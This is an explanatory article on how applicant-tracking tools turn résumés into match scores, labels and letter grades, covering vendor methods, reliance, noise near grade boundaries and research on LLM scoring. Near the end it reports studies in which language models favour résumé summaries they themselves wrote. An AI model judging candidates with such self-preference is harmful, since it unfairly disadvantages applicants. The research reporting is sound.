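# Letter grades and match explanations for recruiters: what they tell a human decision-maker

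## What is a match score, and in what forms do recruiters see it?

A match score is a software-generated measure of how well an application fits a particular job, so the same résumé can score well for one job and badly for another. Recruiters usually see it in an applicant tracking system, the software an employer uses to post jobs, collect applications and track their progress. The score may appear as a letter, a phrase such as "Good match", a row of stars, a label, or a list of requirements with a verdict beside each.

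Employers buy these tools mainly because they receive so many applications. Erin Bortz, who manages corporate recruiting at the cybersecurity company Huntress, receives between 600 and more than 2,000 per role, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*. At two minutes apiece, 600 applications take 20 hours to read and 2,000 take almost 67. Bortz worries that a good candidate who hears nothing for two weeks may have accepted another offer. Since September 2025, Huntress has used an AI tool called Endorsed to review applicants. Bortz's team sets the weight of each requirement and checks both the top and the low matches.

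Those numbers are high, but the average opening also draws many applicants. Fortune (2026) reported in July that about 254 people apply for each job advertised on Greenhouse, a hiring platform with 175,000 live jobs. HR Dive reported that Employ, the company behind the Lever and Jobvite tracking systems, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before. Both companies drew on their own data.

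*Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) used data from another vendor, Ashby, to count applications per hire, which is a different measure because one job can produce several hires or none. The number rose from 121 in the first quarter of 2021 to a peak of 319 in late 2024, and was 291 in early 2026. Over the same five years, the share of applications that led to an interview fell from 7–8% to 4.7% for business roles and 3.6% for technical ones. A Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries produced a similar estimate of one in 20 (*Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage*, The Irish Times, 2026).

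Many recruiters doubt the AI tools they use. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), only 21% of US recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not rejecting qualified candidates, and 8% had no idea what their algorithms prioritize. The US sample behind Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* included 219 recruiters, so 21% is about 46 people if all of them answered. Sampling error alone could shift the figure by five points either way. In Britain, 35% of recruiters told the job board CV-Library that AI tools were making them miss strong candidates, according to IT Brief UK's *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (2026).

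In the newest survey, TestGorilla (2026) questioned 1,428 US talent professionals in August, and 72% said AI had made finding candidates faster. Of that group, a third were no more confident that they had found the right person, and another 18% were less confident. TestGorilla sells skills tests, so it benefits commercially from doubt about other sources of evidence.

These surveys collected opinions about errors but did not count the errors themselves. A recruiter rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. IT Brew reported that the consultancy West Monroe spent six months comparing an AI sourcing tool with its own manual selection. The tool left out candidates whom the human reviewers preferred, so the firm worked with the vendor to adjust it. The adjustment brought the tool's selections closer to the reviewers' choices, but that does not show whether the reviewers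 were right about the candidates.

### From application to screen

Before Talent Matching, Greenhouse's scoring feature, looks at any résumé, a recruiter pastes in the job description and the software proposes a list of skills. The recruiter edits the list, sets the importance of each skill with a slider, and can add years of experience, industry and past job titles. Greenhouse recommends four to six key skills because the score is a single total divided among all the selected skills. According to Greenhouse's FAQ, the software blocks criteria such as gender and warns the recruiter about skills that could stand in for a protected attribute or that it cannot parse from a résumé.

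Greenhouse calls the finished list a "calibration". Statisticians use the word differently. They call a grade calibrated when candidates who receive it succeed as often as the grade implies.

Other vendors set the standard differently. In AI Match, a beta feature from the hiring-software company Hireology, an employer defines up to ten attributes for a job, each with a name and a written prompt explaining what to look for. Talent Fit, a tool shared by Lever and Jobvite, uses the job description as the standard instead of a separate list, so a requirement that the hiring manager forgot to write down doesn't affect the match.

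Next the software parses the résumé, breaking its free-form text into fields such as job titles, degrees and skills. Oracle's *Understand Top Candidate Suggestions* lists the fields its models use. The candidate fields include all of the person's job titles joined together, licences, majors, and responsibilities and achievements in earlier jobs. The models also use the vacancy's title, description, education level, qualifications and responsibilities.

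Information lost at this stage cannot count in the candidate's favour. According to Jobvite's *Talent Fit*, the tool can process a PDF only if it contains text, which rules out a scanned page. Greenhouse puts résumés that its AI cannot process into a separate group for manual review. Talent Fit uses only the résumé, while Hireology's tool also searches the rest of the application, so a driver who enters a licence class only on the application form gets credit for it in Hireology's tool but not in Talent Fit.

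The comparison can be close to word matching or much looser. Greenhouse highlights exact and similar keywords in the résumé. Oracle adds keywords found through machine learning, and uses contextual words to estimate whether a candidate is a manager. According to Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief*, the company strips identifying details from the résumé, then prompts a large language model to act as a recruiter and judge the candidate's fit with the job description. Employ, Lever's parent company, may switch to another language model without telling its customers.

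Greenhouse weights the criteria in its match score. Suppose a recruiter gives four skills the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. A candidate with only the first two skills earns 7 points out of 10, while a candidate with only the last three earns 6, despite having more of the skills the employer asked for. If the software counted matches instead, the order would reverse. Hireology sorts candidates by the number of matched attributes, so an employer who cares about one attribute far more than the others has to look for it in the list. Lever describes its Talent Fit assessment as holistic, with no formula or checklist, so recruiters have no sum to inspect.

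Finally, the software displays the result, and the display usually determines whose application the recruiter reads first. Greenhouse groups candidates by category and orders them by application date within each group, so a candidate's position among the "Good" matches does not reflect fit. Jobvite lets recruiters filter the list to show only matches.

Greenhouse and Hireology both say their tools don't automatically reject anyone, but The Irish Times describes AI filtering as rejecting the vast majority of applications. How recruiters use the list may explain part of the difference. A recruiter can filter for strong matches, fill the interview slots from that group, and then use the bulk action in Greenhouse's table to reject everyone else. In that case the recruiter makes the rejections, but without having read most of the applications.

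A score can also change while the résumé stays the same. When a recruiter edits the criteria in Greenhouse, the software rescores every candidate still in the application review stage. Greenhouse can keep a history of the criteria, so a team can work out which version was used for a particular score.

### The displays compared

Some products, HiredScore and Dayforce among them, show the result as a letter grade. The other common forms carry similar information in different amounts.

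| Form | Product | What the recruiter sees | Detail on each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | HiredScore, Dayforce | One of a few ordered letters, such as A to D | Varies by product |
| Word category | Greenhouse | Strong, Good, Partial or Limited match, or Needs manual review | Matched skills, experience and industries; keywords highlighted in the résumé |
| Stars | Oracle | 0 to 3 stars each for profile, education, experience and skills | The four ratings serve as the explanation |
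| Fit label | Lever | Fit or no fit | Written strengths, key considerations and points to clarify |
| Fit label | Jobvite | A "Talent Fit" label or nothing | Written strengths and points to clarify, in a pop-up |
| Requirement summary | Hireology | Each attribute marked Found, Missing or Unclear | Quotations from the résumé and application, linked to their place in the document |

Oracle gives separate star ratings for criteria such as education and experience, which a single label would combine. A candidate with three stars for education and none for experience may be a recent graduate, while one with the reverse may have learned on the job. Oracle calls the stars relative indicators and tells recruiters to keep reading the résumés of suggested candidates.

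Jobvite's Talent Fit instead shows either a label or nothing. Jobvite says this is simpler to interpret and spares recruiters the awkwardness of recommending someone marked as a weak match. It also says the format helps prevent unintentional bias against candidates who would previously have been shown with a low score. These are design intentions, and Jobvite offers no measurements to support them. An empty space beside a name can mean either a poor match or that the tool never ran, because Talent Fit does not process applications that arrived before the employer switched it on. Recruiters can distinguish the two only by using a filter on the job's own candidate list, which separates "Not Matches" from "No Match Run".

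Recruiters using Talent Fit in Jobvite see only a label when they scan the candidate list. To read the written rationale, which gives the candidate's strengths and some questions to ask, they have to open the profile and expand the summary.

Hireology's labels need the most careful reading. "Missing" means the software did not find evidence of the attribute, but a recruiter in a hurry could easily take it as a fact about the candidate. The candidate may still have the attribute, and Hireology recommends a manual review before any decision. "Unclear" means the evidence is partial, conflicting or ambiguous.

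### A score, its meaning and the reasons for it

A recruiter who opens an application may see its match score as the words "Partial match". By itself, this score supports little more than a rough ordering of applications.

The recruiter may also have a general description of what the scores mean, which is the same for every applicant. Greenhouse's description is roughly that the category reflects how closely the candidate fits criteria that the hiring team chose and weighted. Oracle's guide explains that the education stars consider only the most recent education, so the recruiter can see that an older, more relevant degree may not have counted.

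A separate kind of information explains why a particular candidate received a particular score. Greenhouse's side panel might show that the résumé matched two of the four chosen skills, and Hireology shows the sentence in the résumé that led to a "Found". Recruiters can use this information to look for an error in the individual case, and both products let them override the result. A further question is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the score. This question is pressing when a language model writes the rationale.

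Recruiters do not always get as much information as they want. Greenhouse's *The AI trust tipping point* (2026) acknowledges that AI tools "offer limited visibility into why certain resumes surface", although Greenhouse's own product has a panel meant to show this. None of the five vendors' guides described here states how often candidates in the top category become good employees, so a recruiter can know exactly which skills matched without knowing how well a "Strong match" predicts job performance.

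### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a person says or believes about how dependable a tool is. A recruiter who tells a colleague that the grades are usually right is expressing trust, regardless of how they handle the next application.

Reliance is how far a person's decision moves towards the tool's output. If a recruiter rates a résumé 4 out of 10, sees that the software gave it 8, and settles on 6, the rating has moved two of a possible four points, so the reliance is one half. Agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance, because a recruiter who had settled on 8 before seeing the score would agree with the tool without having relied on it.

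Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong and the person could have done better. For example, the software might mark a forklift licence as missing because the résumé calls it a "lift truck certificate". A recruiter who knows the trade but rejects the applicant because of that mark has over-relied. If the résumé had left the certificate out, the mistake would not be over-reliance, because the recruiter could not have done better from the same document.

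Discounting means giving the tool less weight than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a grade correctly identifies good performers in eight cases out of ten, and a recruiter's first impression does so in six. A recruiter who always follows the first impression when the two conflict is discounting the grade, and the employer loses good hires. The same behaviour would be sensible if the grade were right only half the time.

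How much recruiters trust a screening tool does not show how much they rely on it. In the Greenhouse survey, more than half of US recruiters said they had handed most screening to AI or to applicant tracking systems, HR Dive reported. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*, a trade-press article on the same survey, adds that a quarter of this group were "not very confident" or "not confident at all" in the system that did the screening. With 250 applications waiting, recruiters may use a tool they doubt because they would otherwise have to leave most of the applications unread.

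It is just as possible that a recruiter who speaks well of the tool reads every résumé before looking at the grade. Even the survey's figure for delegation is self-reported, and it does not show how any decision would have gone without the score.

To measure reliance, a researcher has to observe decisions, either by recording a recruiter's judgement before and after the score appears or by giving comparable recruiters the same applications and showing the score to only some of them. Software logs are weaker evidence. Hireology records every result and manual override, but a team could make few overrides because it checked the results and found them sound, or because it never opened the evidence.

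## How is a letter grade assigned?

Workday and Dayforce, which sell software for managing staff, each offer employers a tool that grades job applicants with letters. The grades from Workday's tool, HiredScore, have become part of an age-discrimination lawsuit that HR Dive has covered. The companies' guides are detailed enough to trace a grade from the job description to the recruiter's screen, but they describe how the tools are meant to work and aren't evidence that the grades are accurate.

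### What HiredScore's letters mean

All four definitions in Workday's *Concept* (2023), a help page for recruiters, refer to the job's basic requirements.

| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| A | Meets or exceeds the basic requirements |
| B | Meets the basic requirements |
| C | Meets some but not all of the basic requirements |
| D | Doesn't meet the basic requirements |

The definitions overlap. A candidate who meets every basic requirement and goes no further fits the wording for both A and B. One who meets two out of three fits the wording for C but also, strictly speaking, the wording for D, which covers candidates who haven't met the basic requirements. Presumably D is for people who meet none or very few, though the definitions give no number.

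According to HiredScore, the software uses only what candidates submit with their application and takes it at face value. If a résumé lists a nursing licence, the software counts it, and the employer has to check that it exists.

HiredScore grades each candidate against the job's requirements, independently of the other applicants. Most applicants can therefore get As and Bs if the requirements are common, or Cs and Ds if they are rare. If 60 of 250 applicants get As, the recruiter learns that many applicants claim to meet the basic requirements, but still has to choose among the 60.

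Some candidates get no grade. HiredScore cannot grade a person who applied without a résumé or sent one in an unsupported format. Workday's *FAQ* (2023) lists only DOC, DOCX, PDF, RTF and TXT as supported. HiredScore also gives no grades when the vacancy has no job description, or when the employer is recruiting on campus or for a graduate scheme. According to Lovenberg's *Why Do Some of My Candidates Have N/A Instead of a Grade*, the recruiter sees "N/A" instead of a letter when the software cannot read a résumé. "N/A" carries no information about fit, but a recruiter who filters the list for As and Bs could still miss the candidate.

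Workday warns recruiters that a C or D candidate "might still be a great fit for the role". In its example, an employer advertises for an engineer with a master's degree and ten years of experience. After reviewing the As and Bs, the recruiter opens a C candidate's application, finds a bachelor's degree and eight years of more relevant experience, and decides this person suits the job better. Weiniger's *HiredScore Grades*, an older version of the advice, leaves it to the recruiter to decide which requirements are flexible. If the job description asks for ten years, the software can't determine that eight would be enough.

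The same help page recommends screening by grade as the most efficient method, since candidates with top grades are the most likely to reach an interview. This is weak support for the grades, because recruiters who sort the list by grade read A-graded candidates first, and that alone would give those candidates more interviews.

A recruiter who disagrees with a grade can change it from the candidate's profile. If the recruiter gives a reason, the software displays it in a tooltip, according to Workday's *Reference* (2023).

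### The grading method of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, Workday (2026) released a new way of arriving at the letters, which customers get only if they ask for it.

A parser first extracts qualifications from the job description, labels each one as required or preferred, and sorts it into a section such as experience, education or travel. Workday (2026) added these labels in July, along with a third that marks whether a qualification is "screenable", meaning that a typical résumé contains enough information to judge it. Only screenable qualifications count towards the new grade. Few people mention travel on a résumé, so a requirement to travel one week a month might well be excluded, and a candidate could then get an A without anyone having checked whether they meet it. HiredScore promised on an earlier compliance page that the software never ignores requirements in a job posting, which seems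 hard to reconcile with this step.

Next, a large language model compares the résumé with each remaining qualification separately. The recruiter can read its verdicts and explanations on a screen called Fit & Gap.

The older method translated qualifications into a preset framework. In *Best Practices For Job Descriptions*, Shahar lists what mattered most to HiredScore some years ago: the job's title, description, location, level and function, and any work authorization or visa requirements. A preset framework can easily represent "a degree in computer science" or "four years of experience", but it is less obvious where it would put "has calmed angry customers by phone". Workday expects the language model to handle such nuanced requirements better, but its announcement includes no accuracy figures for either method.

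The results for the basic qualifications then determine whether a candidate gets an A or B, or a C or D. A candidate who meets every basic qualification the software has assessed gets an A or B. The rule seems to imply that missing even one always leads to a C or D, but Workday does not say so explicitly.

Finally, the software separates A from B, and C from D, using the match with the preferred qualifications and the scores on the basic ones. The word "scores" suggests that the model records how well a candidate meets a basic qualification, not only whether they do, so nine years of experience might count for more than three when the job asks for three. Workday does not publish the scale, the number of preferred qualifications needed for an A, or how the software grades a candidate who is strong on one measure and weak on the other.

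The 2023 definitions do not mention preferred qualifications, so an A under the new method can mean something slightly different from an A under the old one. A customer first tries the new method on a few vacancies, then asks Workday to introduce it everywhere from a chosen date. Vacancies opened before that date keep the old method, so some recruiters will see grades from both methods for a while. Customers who do nothing keep the old method for all their vacancies. Those who switch can go back later and have Workday regrade vacancies the old way.

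Under the new rule, an employer can change a candidate's grade by moving one line of the job description. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a separate page from the one on grades, advises employers on writing these descriptions. In its example, an employer wants an integration engineer with a relevant degree and experience in four technical areas. The improved version makes three of those areas preferred qualifications, keeps the degree and UNIX or Linux experience as requirements, and adds a requirement of at least seven years' experience in software development.

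An engineer might have the degree and five years in the field but no experience of shell scripting, one of the three areas that moved. Under the original description, the lack of scripting would probably have meant a C or D. Under the rewritten description, it can no longer lower the grade that far, but falling short of the new seven-year minimum can. Whoever set that minimum may have meant it as a rough guide.

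### How Dayforce grades candidates

Dayforce's grading is off by default. An employer that switches it on must start a one-time learning process, even if it has no past applications, according to Dayforce's *Configure the Candidate Grade Enabled Client Property* (2026). The process analyses old résumés, vacancies and job descriptions, going back to a date the employer chooses.

The software also needs the outcomes of those old applications, which employers record under their own labels. Dayforce's *Configure Candidate Grading* (2025) therefore advises employers to classify these labels first. An employer can mark a status such as "Phone interview" as positive progress, and the software then treats every application that reaches it as a good one. A status marked as neutral does not affect later grades. The employer can also mark each rejection reason as indicating a satisfactory application,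 an unsatisfactory one, or nothing about the application's quality.

If recruiters label every rejected candidate "Not selected", the software cannot distinguish a strong runner-up from someone with none of the right experience, which would make the grades less reliable. Dayforce makes the translation optional but highly recommends it, because an employer can start the learning process only once.

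When someone applies, the software matches keywords in the application with those in the job description and checks the candidate's background against the experience the description asks for. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) warns that accuracy varies with the role and the quality of the description.

Dayforce's software then compares the candidate with earlier candidates by total length of work history and experience in similar roles. If an employer has no history of earlier candidates, grades are based only on the job description until it builds one up. Employers cannot change the factors, whereas Greenhouse lets recruiters adjust a slider for each skill. Dayforce says it fixes the factors for consistency and to reduce bias. It also removes candidates' names before the software screens them.

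After that, the software adjusts its scoring to the employer's decisions, which Dayforce calls training events. Moving a candidate forward is a positive event, and declining one before the interview stage is a negative event. The software typically starts learning once a vacancy has 20 of each.

Twenty positive events may be a lot for one vacancy. Perry found a 4.7% interview rate for business roles. At that rate, it takes about 425 applications to produce 20 interviews, and the average Greenhouse job, which gets about 254 applications, would produce about 12. These figures come from other companies' customers, and a Dayforce employer can reach 20 sooner by counting an earlier step, such as a phone call, as positive progress. But if only applications to the same vacancy count, many ordinary vacancies could close before this kind of learning starts.

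The weight of each element in the grade depends on how likely that element is to lead to an interview. If candidates with long experience in similar roles usually got interviews, while close keyword matches made little difference, similar experience would weigh more than keyword matches. Because the weights depend on the data available at the time of grading, two people with near-identical résumés who apply a month apart could receive different grades.

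Interviews are a convenient target because every employer conducts them long before it knows how anyone performs in the job. But recruiters choose whom to interview. If they choose mostly people with high grades, those interviews become the next positive examples, and the software learns partly from decisions that its earlier grades influenced.

In Dayforce, recruiters see the letter in a column of the candidate list (*View Candidate Grades*, 2025). Clicking the letter opens a "report card" with details of how the software graded the candidate, though some elements may be missing until the vacancy has enough training events. A recruiter who disagrees with the letter can assign a new one on the same screen.

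A separate icon marks candidates whom the software tried and failed to grade, usually because it had no résumé or profile for them, or no job description. Dayforce does not grade internal candidates, and because of a local law, it hides the grades of people who live in New York City.

Managers can also run a report that shows grades alongside the percentages of candidates the employer hired, moved forward or dismissed, according to Dayforce's *Report Library* (2025). An employer could use it to check whether candidates graded A advance more often than those graded C. Here too, a recruiter who reviews the A candidates first will make the grades look better than they are.

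### Written requirements and past decisions

A HiredScore grade is meant to show how well a résumé matches what the employer wrote. A Dayforce grade also reflects which candidates the employer has advanced before.

The difference matters most when an employer's practice differs from its job descriptions. Many descriptions ask for a degree that the employer doesn't insist on. Under HiredScore's new rule, a candidate without the degree would normally get a C or D, however often the employer has interviewed such people. Dayforce's software could learn from past interviews to give the degree little weight. HiredScore compares its product to a "smart mirror" and accepts that the product cannot correct a biased job description.

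It could equally learn a habit the employer would not want to write down. If recruiters have tended to reject people with short work histories, the grades may come to favour long ones, even though the job description never mentioned length. Removing names does not prevent this. A recruiter at such an employer should not treat the grade as an independent second opinion, because it partly repeats the judgement of colleagues who screened earlier applicants.

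The distinction between the two products is less clear than their guides suggest. Workday's December 2024 datasheet, *Responsible AI at HiredScore*, promises to remove any machine learning "from recruiter's past decisions" that turns out to create bias, which implies that HiredScore had learned from such decisions. The March 2026 version, *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, drops the phrase but still describes learning from positive and negative examples of candidates whom employers considered. Neither datasheet explains how these examples affect a grade, and the announcement of the August method does not mention them. Workday still describes the letter as a match between a candidate's reported qualifications and the job's requirements, most recently in *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*.

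### Four candidates for one job

Suppose a hospital advertises for a payroll specialist. The basic qualifications are three years of payroll work, a degree in accounting or a related subject, and experience paying staff in more than one state. The hospital would prefer someone with a payroll certificate, hospital experience and knowledge of union contracts.

Workday does not publish its full rule, so the example makes three assumptions. First, a candidate who misses any basic qualification gets a grade in the lower half. Second, within each half, the higher letter goes to candidates who meet at least half of the preferred qualifications. Third, basic qualifications count only as met or not met.

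| Candidate | Three years of payroll | Degree | Several states | Preferred qualifications met | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Yes (5 years) | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 (all but hospital experience) | A |
| Brandt | Yes (4 years) | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 | B |
| Cole | Yes (11 years) | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | C |
| Dunn | No (1 year) | Yes | No | 0 of 3 | D |

Adler and Cole each meet five of the six qualifications, but Adler has an A and Cole has a C because Cole is missing a basic qualification, which no number of preferred qualifications can make up for. Brandt meets only three and still ranks above Cole, who would have tied for first if the grade simply counted matches.

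Some of these letters depend heavily on the assumptions. If an A required all three preferred qualifications, Adler would drop to a B, the same grade as Brandt. Dunn's D is also debatable, because Dunn has the degree and so meets "some but not all" of the basic requirements, which is the 2023 definition of a C.

Now suppose the hospital moves the degree to the preferred list. Cole meets both remaining basic qualifications and three of the four preferred ones, so Cole's grade rises from a C to an A. The other three grades stay the same.

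Under a Dayforce-style rule, the order would also depend on the hospital's past hiring. Dayforce doesn't publish its weights, so this example assumes only that they behave as its guide describes. With no hiring history, the software would rely on the job description. Adler's and Cole's résumés probably share the most keywords with it, which would put them ahead of Brandt, with Dunn last. Dayforce doesn't describe a separate test for basic qualifications, so Cole would lose at most a few keyword matches for the missing degree.

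Suppose instead that the hospital has often interviewed people with long careers in hospital payroll, whether or not they had degrees, and has turned down most applicants from other industries. Cole resembles the people it interviewed and would probably move into first place. Adler, who has never worked in a hospital, would rank lower than before.

The same advertisement could produce the reverse order at a hospital whose recruiters had the opposite habit. If they mostly interviewed people with three to five years of experience and declined more experienced applicants, perhaps expecting them to want more money, Adler and Brandt would resemble the hospital's successful candidates. Cole easily meets the three-year minimum but could then get a lower grade for having 11 years of experience. Older applicants would also tend to get lower grades, although the advertisement sets no upper limit on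 experience.

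## What does a letter grade leave out?

Suppose a tool scores applications from 0 to 100 and converts the scores into letters, with 80 as the cut-off for an A. Candidates who score 81 and 99 both get an A despite being 18 points apart, while candidates who score 79 and 81 get different letters. A recruiter who sees only the letters cannot tell how far apart two candidates' scores are.

Language models also lose information when they give coarse answers instead of scores. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* with 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They started with résumés that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Four language models judged each résumé 20 times. When three qualifications had changed, scores out of 100 reflected the difference most often, ratings from 1 to 5 less often, and "shortlist"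 or "reject" decisions least often.

In the software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the standard résumé an average score of 72.0. A version missing three of the required qualifications averaged 59.5, and a version with three preferred qualifications added averaged 81.2. The model shortlisted all three versions every time, so a recruiter who saw only the word "shortlist" would have had no reason to read one before another.

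### A candidate close to the line

Software that scores the same application twice may give two different results. For illustration, we can treat each result as the candidate's true score plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 4. The "true score" is the average the software would produce over very many attempts, which may still be a poor guide to the candidate's ability.

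A candidate with a true score of 79 should get a B by the tool's own standard, but an error of +1 or more raises the score to an A. The errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, so +1 is a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean. About 40% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so this candidate gets an A about 40% of the time.

Comparing two candidates involves two errors, and the standard deviation of the difference between those errors is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66 points. If the candidates' true scores are 79 and 81, the software gets the order wrong whenever the errors favour the weaker candidate by more than two points. Two points is 2 ÷ 5.66 = 0.35 standard deviations, so this happens about 36% of the time.

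Letters reverse this pair less often than scores do. The 79 gets an A while the 81 gets a B about 16% of the time (0.40 × 0.40). The letters are in the right order 36% of the time, and both candidates get the same letter the remaining 48%. But when the letters are reversed, the recruiter sees a gap of a whole grade instead of a few points.

The next table shows how quickly the risk falls away from the boundary, and what happens if the error is twice as large.

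| True score | Chance of an A if the error is 4 | Chance of an A if the error is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2% | 16% |
| 76 | 16% | 31% |
| 79 | 40% | 45% |
| 81 | 60% | 55% |
| 84 | 84% | 69% |
| 88 | 98% | 84% |

A vendor could reduce the error by scoring each application several times and averaging the results. Averaging four independent scores would halve the error from 4 to 2, and the candidate at 79 would then get an A about 31% of the time. Averaging would not correct a mistake the software makes every time, such as failing to recognize a foreign degree.

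Grades based on a checklist, such as those under HiredScore's newer rule, have a similar weakness. Suppose a job has five basic qualifications and the software judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A candidate who meets all five would get five correct verdicts only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If one wrong verdict is enough to lower the grade to a C, nearly a quarter of fully qualified candidates would get a C or D.

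### How people read labelled categories

Recruiters may also see a larger gap between candidates on either side of a grade boundary than the scores justify. In *Classification and Quantitative Judgement* (1963), the psychologists Henri Tajfel and A. L. Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines. For one group, the four shorter lines were labelled A and the four longer ones B. This group overestimated the difference between the longest A line and the shortest B line. People who saw no letters, or letters unrelated to length, did not exaggerate it in the same way. The study found weaker evidence that a shared letter made lines seem more alike.

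Corneille, Klein and colleagues (2002) repeated the experiment in *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*. Their participants exaggerated more when they estimated in an unfamiliar unit, such as inches for people used to centimetres. Most recruiters probably don't have a good sense of what one point of a match score means, so they might rely on the letter more than they would if the score used a familiar unit.

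Isaac and Schindler (2014), in *The Top-Ten Effect*, found that people exaggerate the difference between items on either side of a round number, such as 10th and 11th place. Fisher, Newman and Dhar (2018), in *Seeing Stars*, found that people tend to sort customer ratings into good and bad, without distinguishing enough between four stars and five. If recruiters did the same with letters, they might treat As and Bs as nearly equal and see a large gap between a B and a C.

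None of these experiments involved recruiters choosing applicants. No published test seems to have shown some recruiters "79" and "81" and others "B" and "A" for the same two people. The effect could be smaller in hiring, because a recruiter can open the résumé, whereas Tajfel and Wilkes's participants saw only a line and a letter. It could also be larger for a recruiter who has 250 applications and opens only the As.

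### Does the same application get the same score?

Reliability is whether the same application gets the same score when the software scores it again. Privacy International, a British campaign group, tested two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 and reported the results that July.

Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how staff opened free trial accounts as an employer and posted ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two members of staff acted as the candidates, using their real work histories. For each role, ten copies of the candidate applied with the same CV, first one to each vacancy and then all ten to a single vacancy.

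Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, according to Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*. On Talenteria, the testers set automatic rules under which a score below 6 out of 10 meant rejection, 6 to 9 an interview, and 9 or above an offer. Scores for identical CVs varied enough to turn an interview into a rejection. The testers also couldn't tell from the settings which outcome a score of exactly 6 or 9 would lead to.

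The test covered two people and two roles, so it can show that such inconsistency occurs, but not how often it affects ordinary applicants. In its published reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that AI evaluation "may involve some variability" and pointed out that human reviewers can also weigh the same CV differently. It added that the trial had used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation, while the product now uses the GPT-5 family and more specific scoring criteria. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month. Updates may well improve the scores, but two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart may be scored by different versions of the software.

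Larger experiments have found smaller errors. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine language models score 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, four times each. On a scale from 1 to 10, each model's standard deviation across the four attempts averaged half a point or less. Half a point is equivalent to between five and six points on a 100-point scale, so the error of 4 in the example above is realistic.

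Whether half a point matters depends on the candidates. In the same study, the better-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher on average than the others, a gap that errors of this size would seldom reverse. Rankings near the cutoff were less stable. The researchers took the top 25 of 50 candidates by CV score, then added a cover letter written by the same AI model to every application. About two of the 25 (8%) lost their places in the top group. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to scoring noise, but the letters may have caused some of the movement, since they gave the evaluator more text to judge.

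*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested how consistently several AI chatbots rate résumés. The standard error of measurement, which is the typical error in a single rating, ranged from 3.58 to 8.20. The upper figure is close to the error assumed in the right-hand column of the table above, where a candidate eight points below the cut-off has a 16% chance of an A.

Switching models can change a result more than rerunning the same model. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés, and GPT-5.1 was noticeably more generous than the other two. Roy and colleagues looked for the score at which each of four models switched from rejecting to shortlisting. The best-fitting cut-off was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. A score of 65 would therefore correspond to shortlisting by the first two models and rejection by the other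 two. If Employ changed the language model behind Talent Fit, its labels could change meaning in the same way, even if no one edited a job description.

Layout and wording can also change the result. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested résumés that gave the same qualifications but differed in wording, structure and polish, excluding any version that altered the underlying evidence. Across six set-ups with open models, systems that could identify the stronger candidates did not always make stable decisions when only the presentation changed. Formatting the prompts the way the models had learned to expect improved the choice of candidates in several cases, but the instability remained.

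The order of the résumés can also bias tools that compare candidates directly. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés at once, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. For two of them, the effect was so large that the weaker résumé usually won when it came second. A product that grades each candidate separately avoids this error.

Some vendors use AI for only part of the scoring. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a system in which AI matches the skills and a fixed calculation then turns the matches into a score. The same matches always produce the same score, but if the AI recognizes "stakeholder management" in a résumé on one run and misses it on the next, the score will change.

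Human screeners are inconsistent too. The résumé-builder company Kickresume tested six recruiters, according to HRreview's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes*. Their average agreement was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six people are too few to represent a profession, and Kickresume has a commercial interest in the subject. The result is still a reason not to assume that recruiters are consistent when comparing software with them.

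### Do AI-written résumés get higher scores?

Privacy International's candidates also applied with CVs written by ChatGPT. They gave it their names, previous jobs and the full text of the vacancy, and asked for a CV based on the posting. These CVs left out the names of employers and universities, yet both platforms scored them higher than the CVs the candidates had written themselves.

This could mean that the software favoured AI writing, or that it favoured CVs full of phrases from the advertisement. Talenteria gives the second explanation, saying that a CV tailored to the wording of a job description may look like a better match because it contains more of the same terms. The test cannot separate the two explanations, because the CVs ChatGPT wrote were also the tailored ones.

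Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran an experiment that separates them. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models became common and asked several models to write a new summary for each one, using the rest of the résumé but no job advertisement. A model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger, without reference to a particular job.

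The larger models chose their own version far more often, even after the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing. The reported bias is the chance that a model chooses its own version minus the chance that it chooses the other, and it ranged from 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's 82% corresponds to choosing its own summary about 91 times in 100. The three models checked against human judges also tended to choose their own summary when the judges thought the human one was better.

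To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting for four interviews, with five people each entered twice, once with each kind of summary. Applications with a summary written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. Sales and accounting had some of the largest gaps.

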